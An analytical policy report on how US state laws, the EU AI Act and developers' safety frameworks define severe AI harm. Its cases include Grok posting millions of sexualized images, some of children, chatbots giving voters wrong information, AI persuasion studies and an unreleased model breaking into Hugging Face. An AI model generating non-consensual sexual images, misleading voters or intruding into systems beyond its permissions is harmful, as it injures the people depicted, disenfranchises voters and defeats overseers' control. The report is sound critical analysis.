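In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports a count of more than 4.4 million images from Grok between December 31 and January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. That count included all images, so several organizations also estimated how many were sexual.

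| Source | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 | 65% were sexualized images of men, women or children, or about 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |

The percentages differ partly because the organizations counted different things. The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, also included men and children and counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the center's count as 12,995 of the 20,000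 images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used the broader category of minimal attire and found that 81% of the people in those images appeared to be women.

The centre found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, without allowing for mistakes about age. AI Forensics' figure for young people, 2% of all images, is not comparable because it includes non-sexual images and covers anyone who seemed to be 18 or younger.

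Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigating whether the images broke local laws, Conger and colleagues report. Indonesia and Malaysia announced that they would block the tool, according to *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*, and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation disgusting and shameful. X first limited image creation to paying users and later said Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. These limits didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still generate sexual images in private.

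Grok made and posted the images, so its contribution is much easier to establish than a chatbot's contribution to fraud or suicide. The counts don't show how many different people appeared in the images, how many of them had consented or what happened to them afterwards. Some users might have turned to another tool if Grok had refused. But Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted only 43,000 videos at its peak, so existing sites seem very unlikely to have produced a similar number in nine days.

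The episode is also easier to count as a single incident than the other harms are. It involved one product and one public account over less than two weeks, and interest surged after Elon Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini on December 31. A court might therefore find only one incident if it counted by cause, but it would probably find millions if it looked for an unbroken chain of events, because each one involved a new decision by a user.

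Either way, the images would not reach the threshold. A sexualized photograph can cause severe distress, but it does not kill anyone, and the person in it usually loses no property. At least 51 people would have to suffer mental harm serious enough to count as a "serious injury". Even then, making the images is not on the conduct list, whose four crimes do not include the grave crime of producing sexual images of children.

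Sexual images are most likely to involve a listed crime through extortion, since criminals can threaten to publish them unless the victim pays. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion in 2025, and the losses it lists by age group total about $44 million. Those figures include cases involving real photographs as well as fake ones. The human-oversight condition would probably also exclude sextortion cases where people choose the victims and make the threats.

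### Persuasion

In experiments, AI models can be very good at changing people's opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI model. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a non-political chat, elite competitive debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

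The models' main advantage was speed. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Because the researchers had assigned people at random, the study is good evidence that the conversations caused the change in opinions. It is weaker evidence about ordinary life, because people are rarely paid to discuss a policy with a stranger for 14 minutes.

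*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closer to testing cumulative influence. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

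Many small, covert attempts therefore had much less effect than one concentrated conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force people into an openly persuasive conversation. But political campaigns can start such conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. The result for covert attempts also depends on how often the policy came up, so it might not hold for a subject that users discuss every day.

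Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in these studies have not appeared in the real world. This is a reasonable challenge to predictions of mass manipulation, although successful covert persuasion would be hard to notice.

The definition would exclude this kind of influence even if the effects were much larger. A 1-percentage-point shift among ten million people would change a net 100,000 answers to a yes-or-no policy question, but would cause no deaths, injuries or property loss. Persuading someone to change their mind isn't on the conduct list either.

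### Wrong answers about voting

Chatbots can also affect an election by giving voters wrong information. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots before the November midterms. Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm, ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using questions that real voters ask. According to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's reporting, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

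The error rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it found similar results on the public website.

Other tests found higher rates with different measures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a September study in which nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), six chatbots were asked to prepare guides for addresses in every American county. In 48% of cases, the chatbot did not give the address's congressional district. An incomplete guide is less likely than a false deadline to make someone lose their vote, so these percentages don't measure the same danger.

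All three tests counted bad answers but did not measure their effect on turnout. Some voters would check another source, and others would have found the same mistake through a search engine. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to know how many people relied on each wrong answer and then failed to vote.

A lost vote is not an injury or a loss of property, so the definition excludes it however many voters are affected. A wrong answer about a deadline is not on the conduct list either. The exclusion for publicly accessible information might also rule out some of the errors, since Schaul and Duncan found that chatbots often repeated mistakes from websites. But many of those websites seemed to have used AI, so they might not count as public sources.

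### Unsupervised fraud

An AI agent that runs scams by itself is the most likely exception, because its thefts would already meet the other main tests. Without the single-incident test, they would pass the $1 billion threshold with about 6,900 victims, at the average loss for AI-related investment complaints. That is fewer than a tenth of the people who reported investment fraud to the FBI in 2025. But there is no good estimate of how much fraud AI agents already commit without human supervision, because victims usually can't tell whether a person read a message before the agent sent it.

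Hackenburg and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can persuade people to donate money. In their fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and a model increased it by about 21 pence, compared with an unrelated conversation. The charity was real and the researchers provided the money, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model could persuade someone to hand over their savings. The experiment shows that the model could make the request without a human writing its replies.

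Criminals also have an obvious reason to automate. The FBI describes scammers using AI to generate thousands of conversations quickly, each different enough to seem personal. A gang with a few employees could not read them all carefully, so its supervision might be too slight to be "meaningful". A developer might see an account running day and night with almost no human input but might not see an employee approving each payment in another program.

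Without the single-incident test, a large developer that foresaw a material risk of its model stealing more than $1 billion through scams it ran without human supervision would have to cover that risk in its safety framework, even if each victim lost only a few thousand dollars.

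## Severity thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks

A developer can set a lower threshold in its safety framework than the law does, or include harms that build up slowly. The largest developers mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which is close to the statutes' conduct lists. They disagree more about how large a harm has to be to count, and about manipulation, on which OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions in 2025.

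### How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI has two documents with different thresholds. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's own approach, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with California's act and the EU's code of practice, uses figures close to California's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "severe" harm without giving a figure. xAI, the developer of Grok, has changed its definition twice since its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025), in the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) and in a new version of that framework (June 2026).

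| Document | Severity threshold | Tied to one event? | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No, but the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes, for harm measured by these figures | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation |
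| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | No figure | No | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Not explicitly, though xAI calls them "events" | For this threshold, weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism |
| xAI, December 2025 | Includes California's definition | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Malicious use, loss of control |
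| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | No | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times for money. The $6.34 billion Binance theft would be about 3% of OpenAI's monetary threshold. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with smaller harms. OpenAI's definition is wider than California's in one respect, because "economic damage" would include a port's lost sales after hackers shut it down, whether or not anyone lost property.

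OpenAI's compliance document follows California's act closely but counts only deaths, whereas the act also counts serious injuries. A chemical attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would exceed the act's threshold but not OpenAI's figure. The difference probably matters little in practice, because OpenAI presents its figures as examples of severe harm and the act's definition applies to the company anyway.

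### OpenAI's test for slow harm

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, none of which is a single-incident test. The harm must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last criterion is looser than a single-incident test because harm that builds up over years can meet it if nobody can stop or reverse that harm.

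It would still probably exclude small frauds. If the frauds from the earlier example grew a hundredfold, to $200 billion a year, they would be severe by OpenAI's figure. They might also be net new, because OpenAI's criterion covers outcomes that were previously impossible at the same scale or cost. But the total would take a year to build up, and banks, police and OpenAI could respond during that time, so OpenAI could reasonably conclude that the harm was neither immediate nor beyond remedy.

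### From severity to capability tests

Companies test what a model can do and compare the result with a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which they think severe harm becomes more likely. They use this approach because they can't directly test whether a model will kill 50 people or 2,000. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model has High biological and chemical capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It has Critical capability if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the full engineering process for certain biological threats without human intervention.

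The top two tiers for weapons in the compliance document use almost the same words, although the casualty figure is about a fortieth as large. The same capabilities may create both sizes of risk. For example, a model that helps a novice make a nerve agent could contribute to 60 deaths or 6,000. Still, the similar wording suggests that the exact severity figure has little effect on how OpenAI tests for weapons. The definition of severe harm has more influence on which subjects get a capability threshold.

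In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a tier of *tracked capability levels*, which concern harm that is "significant but not severe", below its *critical capability levels*, which concern severe harm. A nerve agent attack with 60 victims might belong in either tier. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organization GovAI, welcomes the new tier but criticizes Google for not explaining the difference between significant and severe harm from weapons. The lower tier also has no level for cyberattacks or manipulation.

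### xAI's changing definition

The thresholds xAI used in August 2025 matched those in the July draft of SB 53, then before the legislature. On December 30, two days before the act took effect, xAI published a framework that quoted California's definition in full. It also required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on one company test, and to be dishonest less than half the time on another that pressures models to lie.

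The June 2026 version replaces the quotation and these limits with a description of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, which is close to the EU's definition of systemic risk. In ten months, xAI went from its own casualty figure to California's and then to none. The change does not alter xAI's duties under California law, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge how large a harm the company would find unacceptable. The broader wording could cover cumulative harm, but whether it does in practice depends on which risk scenarios xAI chooses to assess.

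### Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In December 2025, Anthropic announced a compliance framework that it said covered cyberattacks, the four kinds of weapon in the statute, sabotage by AI models and loss of control. It did not list manipulation or fraud. Because the framework is meant to satisfy SB 53, it must address risks at California's threshold, whatever severity level Anthropic uses elsewhere. The company also has a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which predates the act.

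METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among twelve companies with published policies. Meta's and Microsoft's policies include conditions for halting development, but METR lists none for Amazon. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its five criteria for choosing risks.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, treated persuasion as a potentially catastrophic capability. Its Critical level for persuasion described content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk, so a persuasion score above medium could have stopped a release.

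OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework in April 2025, arguing that many problems with AI persuasion need system-wide or society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm. It said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. It also pointed to its work on technical standards and state legislation for showing where AI-generated content comes from.

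The second reason depends on criteria that OpenAI introduced in the same revision, and the company did not say which of them persuasion failed to meet. The most likely one is the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because a propaganda campaign takes time and its targets can change their minds again. Experiments give OpenAI some support, since covert persuasion had little effect and the effects of open persuasion mostly faded. But the experiments tested existing models, and the old Critical level described a much more persuasive model.

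In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with some kinds of persuasion but did not think this was a reason for OpenAI to stop tracking it. Mowshowitz argued that society could not cope with a model that could convince almost anyone, and that a company should measure this ability long before it becomes dangerous. OpenAI said it would keep studying persuasion, which partly answers the objection, but under the revised framework no result from those studies would by itself require new safeguards or delay a release.

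OpenAI's revised framework has *research categories* for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons into this group and promised further work on measuring the risk. It could have taken the same middle course with persuasion, but it did not and did not explain why.

The compliance document of May 2026 includes manipulation again, covering influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Under the EU's code, companies are expected to consider this risk. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and sets no tiers for manipulation, although it sets them for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It says monitoring after release may be a better response than testing beforehand. OpenAI therefore treats manipulation much as it did in April 2025, though now under a formal heading.

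The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach (2026), but it may soon change. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. An unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another model, Astra, seemed close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out plans for monitoring, alignment and security but does not mention persuasion. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework's existing definition of Critical and concluded that Astra had reached that level.

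### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

Five months after OpenAI's decision, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes a company representative saying that Google DeepMind had developed new evaluations for this capability.

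The definition refers to expected harm, not to one incident, so many small harms could count towards it, possibly including some fraud. If a model became so persuasive that scammers could use it to empty millions of savings accounts, it would be changing beliefs and behaviour, and the total harm could be severe. This would count only if Google treated people's financial decisions as a high-stakes context, and the framework does not list which contexts are high-stakes.

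Google notes that manipulation does harm more slowly than some other misuse and that society can defend itself, which resembles OpenAI's case for removing persuasion from its framework. But OpenAI's criteria exclude slow harm that could be remedied, while Google's framework includes such harm and treats its slowness and society's defenses as reasons to avoid very costly security for the model's weights.

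The April 2026 update kept the manipulation level and raised its recommended security to the standard used for weapons and cyberattacks. Google calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. Before external deployment, a model that reached it would need a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, though low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, may be exempt. OpenAI has no comparable threshold for manipulation. Neither does xAI's latest framework, which names manipulation as one of four main risks but has sections on specific measures for only the other three.

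### Which promises the law enforces

Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that California can penalize a large developer for breaking its own published framework. A voluntary promise can therefore create legal risk if a company includes it in that framework.

OpenAI identifies the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the California act. If OpenAI stopped monitoring for influence operations, the attorney general might argue that the company had violated its own framework. OpenAI could reply that the passages on manipulation have no legal force under the act because they do not concern catastrophic risk. The attorney general would also have trouble proving a violation, because OpenAI says only that monitoring may be the best approach and does not specify how much monitoring it will do.

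The Preparedness Framework contains some firmer commitments than the compliance document. If a model reaches a Critical level, OpenAI says in the framework that it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The compliance document has no equally explicit rule. Keeping the documents separate lets OpenAI try stricter commitments without clearly exposing itself to penalties under the act. That may encourage companies to promise more in voluntary documents, but it also makes those promises easier to abandon. The GovAI reviewer thinks separate compliance documents are unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's apparent decision not to write one.

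Even when developers' safety commitments are legally binding, compliance is hard to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which should help, though mainly with commitments about catastrophic risk.

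### What is left to usage policies

Developers handle most fraud, influence operations and conversations about self-harm through usage policies, rules for the model's own behaviour and teams that investigate abuse. A usage policy usually has no severity threshold, so if it bans fraud, a scam that takes $200 violates it, as does one that takes $2 million. Usage policies therefore cover far more harm than safety frameworks do, but the usual response to a violation is to refuse a request or close an account. A company can enforce its policy against thousands of scammers without estimating how much they stole in total or deciding what total would be too high.

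| Harm | Place in the frameworks | Main response outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Not a category of its own, though OpenAI's loss-of-control category includes autonomous theft | Refusals, monitoring and account closures |
| Influence operations | OpenAI names them under manipulation, and Google's manipulation level could cover them | OpenAI's ban on political campaigning, investigations and threat reports |
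| Self-harm | Not a category | Training on how to respond, research on emotional well-being and product safeguards |

OpenAI investigates misuse, including influence operations, and publishes threat reports about what it finds. These reports can show how a campaign worked, but they cover only the operations that OpenAI detects and chooses to disclose, so they are poor evidence of the total amount of fraud or propaganda.

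The most detailed figures on self-harm also come from OpenAI itself, not an independent auditor. In October 2026, OpenAI listed a community safety report and new protections for teenagers on its safety news page, separately from its two frameworks.

xAI's experience shows how a framework can miss a harm that is already happening. In the framework dated December 30, 2025, xAI wrote that it monitored public interactions with Grok on X and responded rapidly to the kinds of risk the document covered. The surge in sexualized images began the next day. The framework promised that models would refuse requests showing clear intent to commit crimes that risked severe harm, which might have applied to some of the images, but it had no test or threshold for them. The restrictions on Grok came after the images had spread.

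Journalists and nonprofits could count those images because Grok posted them publicly, but they could not do the same for private chats. xAI noted in December that the privacy of most AI use limits what third parties can report. Researchers would usually need a company's records to count scam messages or dangerous advice about suicide.

Companies are starting to give outsiders more access, mostly for other purposes. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The work on monitoring could help show how well OpenAI detects misuse, but the announcement does not specifically list fraud losses or chatbots' effects on mental health as subjects.

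Some outside reviewers consider present harms. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) flagged the industry's turn to military uses as an emerging source of current harm. The index gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and xAI a failing one, moving xAI from fourth place to seventh. A company embarrassed by its grade may improve its policies or publish more data, but the grades don't measure how many users lost money or hurt themselves.

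## Systemic risk in European Union law

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute publishes in an annotated version, defines *systemic risk* in one sentence, with no minimum number of deaths and no sum of money. A risk has to meet three conditions:

1. It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
2. It has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
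3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the company that trains a model, through the businesses that build on it, to the people who use their products.

The definition does not require the harm to come from one event, so many small harms can count together. It also does not list types of conduct, so it does not matter whether a person was supervising the model. The main obstacle to including cumulative harm is the first condition, which does not depend on the amount of harm.

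### The three conditions

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A risk that older or smaller models create equally well is not specific to those capabilities. The ten million frauds of $200 each could therefore fail the first condition, despite costing $2 billion in total, if a free model from two years ago can write equally convincing letters from a fake bank. They might meet it if the fraudsters needed a new model that could hold thousands of phone conversations at once and adapt to each victim.

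The comparison with the best models also changes over time, so a risk can stop being systemic when cheaper models catch up, even if the harm keeps growing. This is especially likely with cumulative harm because it takes time to build up.

The word "specific" could mean that only the most advanced models create the risk, or that these models make it noticeably worse. The first reading seems too strict, because the EU's code of practice treats cyberattacks as a systemic risk even though hackers were attacking power grids before such models existed.

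A model's reach alone can satisfy the second condition. Annex XIII of the Act, which guides the Commission when it designates models, presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, which reproduces a passage from the Act's preamble, goes further, stating that a model can present systemic risks through either its high-impact capabilities or its reach. That is hard to reconcile with Article 3(65), which requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities whatever the model's reach. A widely used model with mediocre capabilities could fall under the rules and have hardly any systemic risks to assess.

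The third condition suits cumulative harm better than a single disaster. If 3,000 companies build their products on a model that gives bad advice about medicines, the flaw reaches all of their customers. A nerve agent attack on one station does not spread through the value chain in this way, although the model's ability to help can, since anyone with access could plan a similar attack.

### Democratic processes and civic discourse

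Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes" among the possible systemic risks, along with the spread of false or discriminatory content, although Article 3(65) does not mention elections. The recital's long list also includes the risk of a "particular event" setting off a chain reaction that affects up to an entire city, which is the closest the recital comes to the American single-incident test.

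Recitals help courts interpret an act but do not create duties. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. A court could therefore use recital 110 to decide that "society as a whole" includes elections, but not to drop the condition about high-impact capabilities. If an outdated chatbot gave ten million voters the wrong polling date, the risk would probably still fall outside the definition.

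The phrase "civic discourse" comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. Article 34(1)(c), in Prighter's copy of the law, requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), on protecting elections, quote the same words. Neither Article 34 nor the AI Act's definition uses the phrase "public discourse". Recital 120 of the AI Act mentions civic discourse, but only to describe what platforms must do under the DSA. The code of practice lists democratic processes and freedom of expression instead.

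Article 34 also covers gender-based violence, the protection of minors and serious harm to mental well-being. The DSA therefore has a binding article on several harms that the AI Act covers only in general terms. But these duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, points out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that they would cover a model developer only if it also ran such a platform or search engine and used its model there. X, where Grok posted sexualized images, comes close to meeting these conditions, but a company that only sells access to a model does not.

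Even a binding article has not guaranteed careful assessments. The platforms published their second set of DSA risk reports in November 2025, and *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, finds no substantive change in how the platforms understand and address risks to civic discourse. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* gives a similarly sobering account of the DSA's performance in recent elections in Romania, Germany and Poland. The article's wording has at least given regulators something to enforce. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over election risks in December 2024, as *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections* recounts.

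### How the code of practice applies the definition

Independent experts drafted the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the European Commission published it on July 10, 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, and other companies have to show this in some other way.

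Only the chapter on safety and security deals with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its text. Every signatory with a model in the systemic-risk class must assess four risks:

- *weapons*, meaning help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- *loss of control*, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
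- *cyber offence*, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- *harmful manipulation*, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

The first three resemble the American conduct lists, except that cyber offence includes attacks directed by human hackers. Manipulation is the category that most easily covers cumulative harm. A campaign that tells ten million voters slightly different lies would fit, even if each lie has little effect. Fraud might also fit, because the code mentions deception and personalized targeting, but the word "strategic" suggests a plan, which many unconnected fraudsters do not share.

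To find other systemic risks, a signatory first lists possible risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. The code gives examples, including public mental health, discrimination, privacy, economic security, democratic processes and non-consensual intimate images. Most of the documented harms that do not meet California's definition could at least appear on this list.

The company then decides which of these risks are systemic. Each one has to meet the three conditions in Article 3(65), and the code adds six characteristics that contribute to the decision:

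- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can develop faster than people can respond.
- It can set off other risks.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The harm from small frauds grows with a model's reach, but it builds up slowly, banks can refund some of the money, and it takes many fraudsters to do much damage. A company could reasonably conclude either that these frauds are a systemic risk or that they are not, since a risk does not need all six characteristics to be systemic.

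Suppose a developer suspects its chatbot makes psychosis worse in some users. Public mental health is among the code's examples, so the developer should consider this risk. If the problem comes from a new model's long memory and unusually persuasive conversation, the risk may be specific to high-impact capabilities. If a much weaker model has the same effect because it agrees with everything a user writes, the developer can drop the risk from its list, regardless of how many people become ill.

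Once a company identifies a systemic risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a percentage with a range of damage in euros, or only a label such as "moderate". The company may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for what it may have missed, and it must send its reasons to the AI Office. The American state acts have no comparable rule against releasing a model.

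At this stage, for each of the four listed risks, a signatory must define tiers of model capability in advance, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For any other systemic risk, it can choose different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

### What the drafters dropped

The first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed six main risks. According to the law firm DLA Piper, these were the four that were later kept, plus large-scale discrimination and the automated use of models for AI research. Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, notes that the entry on manipulation covered election interference, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". The last of these harms is almost entirely cumulative, since no single conversation could cause it.

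| Version | Main risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation, automated AI research, large-scale discrimination | The draft suggested that there might be more, such as risks to public health |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | An optional list, including discrimination and privacy |
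| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must follow a procedure to identify them |

The final code still includes automated AI research, under loss of control. Discrimination became one example in the list that companies consult when they look for other risks.

The drafters justified the optional list by arguing that other laws deal with these risks better, including the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, data protection law and the DSA. CDT replies that these laws leave gaps. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to *AI systems*, meaning finished products such as a program for screening job applicants, not to the models inside them. The company that sells the screening program must manage risks it can reasonably reduce through the program's design, but it may be unable to fix a bias in a model another company trained. Data protection authorities decide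 case by case whether their law applies to a model.

The text of Article 3(65) gave the drafters a better argument. If a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, ordinary discrimination fits the definition poorly, because simple hiring software can also discriminate. CDT answers that the Act treats systemic risk as growing with reach as well as capability, and it cites research in which larger language models understood African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. This research is good evidence that discrimination can get worse as models improve, but it covers only one form of discrimination and does not show that most discrimination by AI depends on advanced capabilities.

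The final procedure partly meets such critics' objections. Signatories must now look for risks beyond the four, a task that CDT complained the third draft left to the industry. But the procedure keeps the condition that CDT disliked most. The experts who chaired the drafting even urged the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

### Who signed and what they assess

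The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The safety chapter applies only to companies with a model in the systemic-risk class. Its chairs assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies, including any that did not sign.

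The largest signatories' published frameworks are one test of whether the search for other risks has identified any. OpenAI's compliance document and xAI's June 2026 framework cover exactly the code's four risks. Google DeepMind's framework covers much the same risks, since its section on AI research and misalignment overlaps with loss of control. METR's example template, based mainly on the code's third draft, also lists the four. None of these documents has a separate category for discrimination, mental health, privacy or consumer fraud.

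This suggests that these companies have not classed any other societal risk as systemic. The code requires each framework to explain how the company decides whether each systemic risk is acceptable, so a fifth risk should appear there. The evidence is not conclusive, because companies give the AI Office their full frameworks but may publish only summaries. They describe their search for other risks in a separate report on each model, which they also don't have to publish in full. A company may therefore have studied discrimination at length and decided that it was not systemic without the public knowing.

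Some signatories also seem to fall short on manipulation, one of the four risks that the code requires every signatory to assess. The code requires capability tiers for these four risks and allows alternatives only for other risks. OpenAI's compliance document sets no tiers for manipulation, and xAI's framework has no section on specific measures against it. Google DeepMind's critical capability level for manipulation would count as a tier.

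### Serious incidents and widespread infringements

The AI Act has two further terms for harm that companies must report. Under Article 3(49), a *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
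- serious harm to property or the environment.

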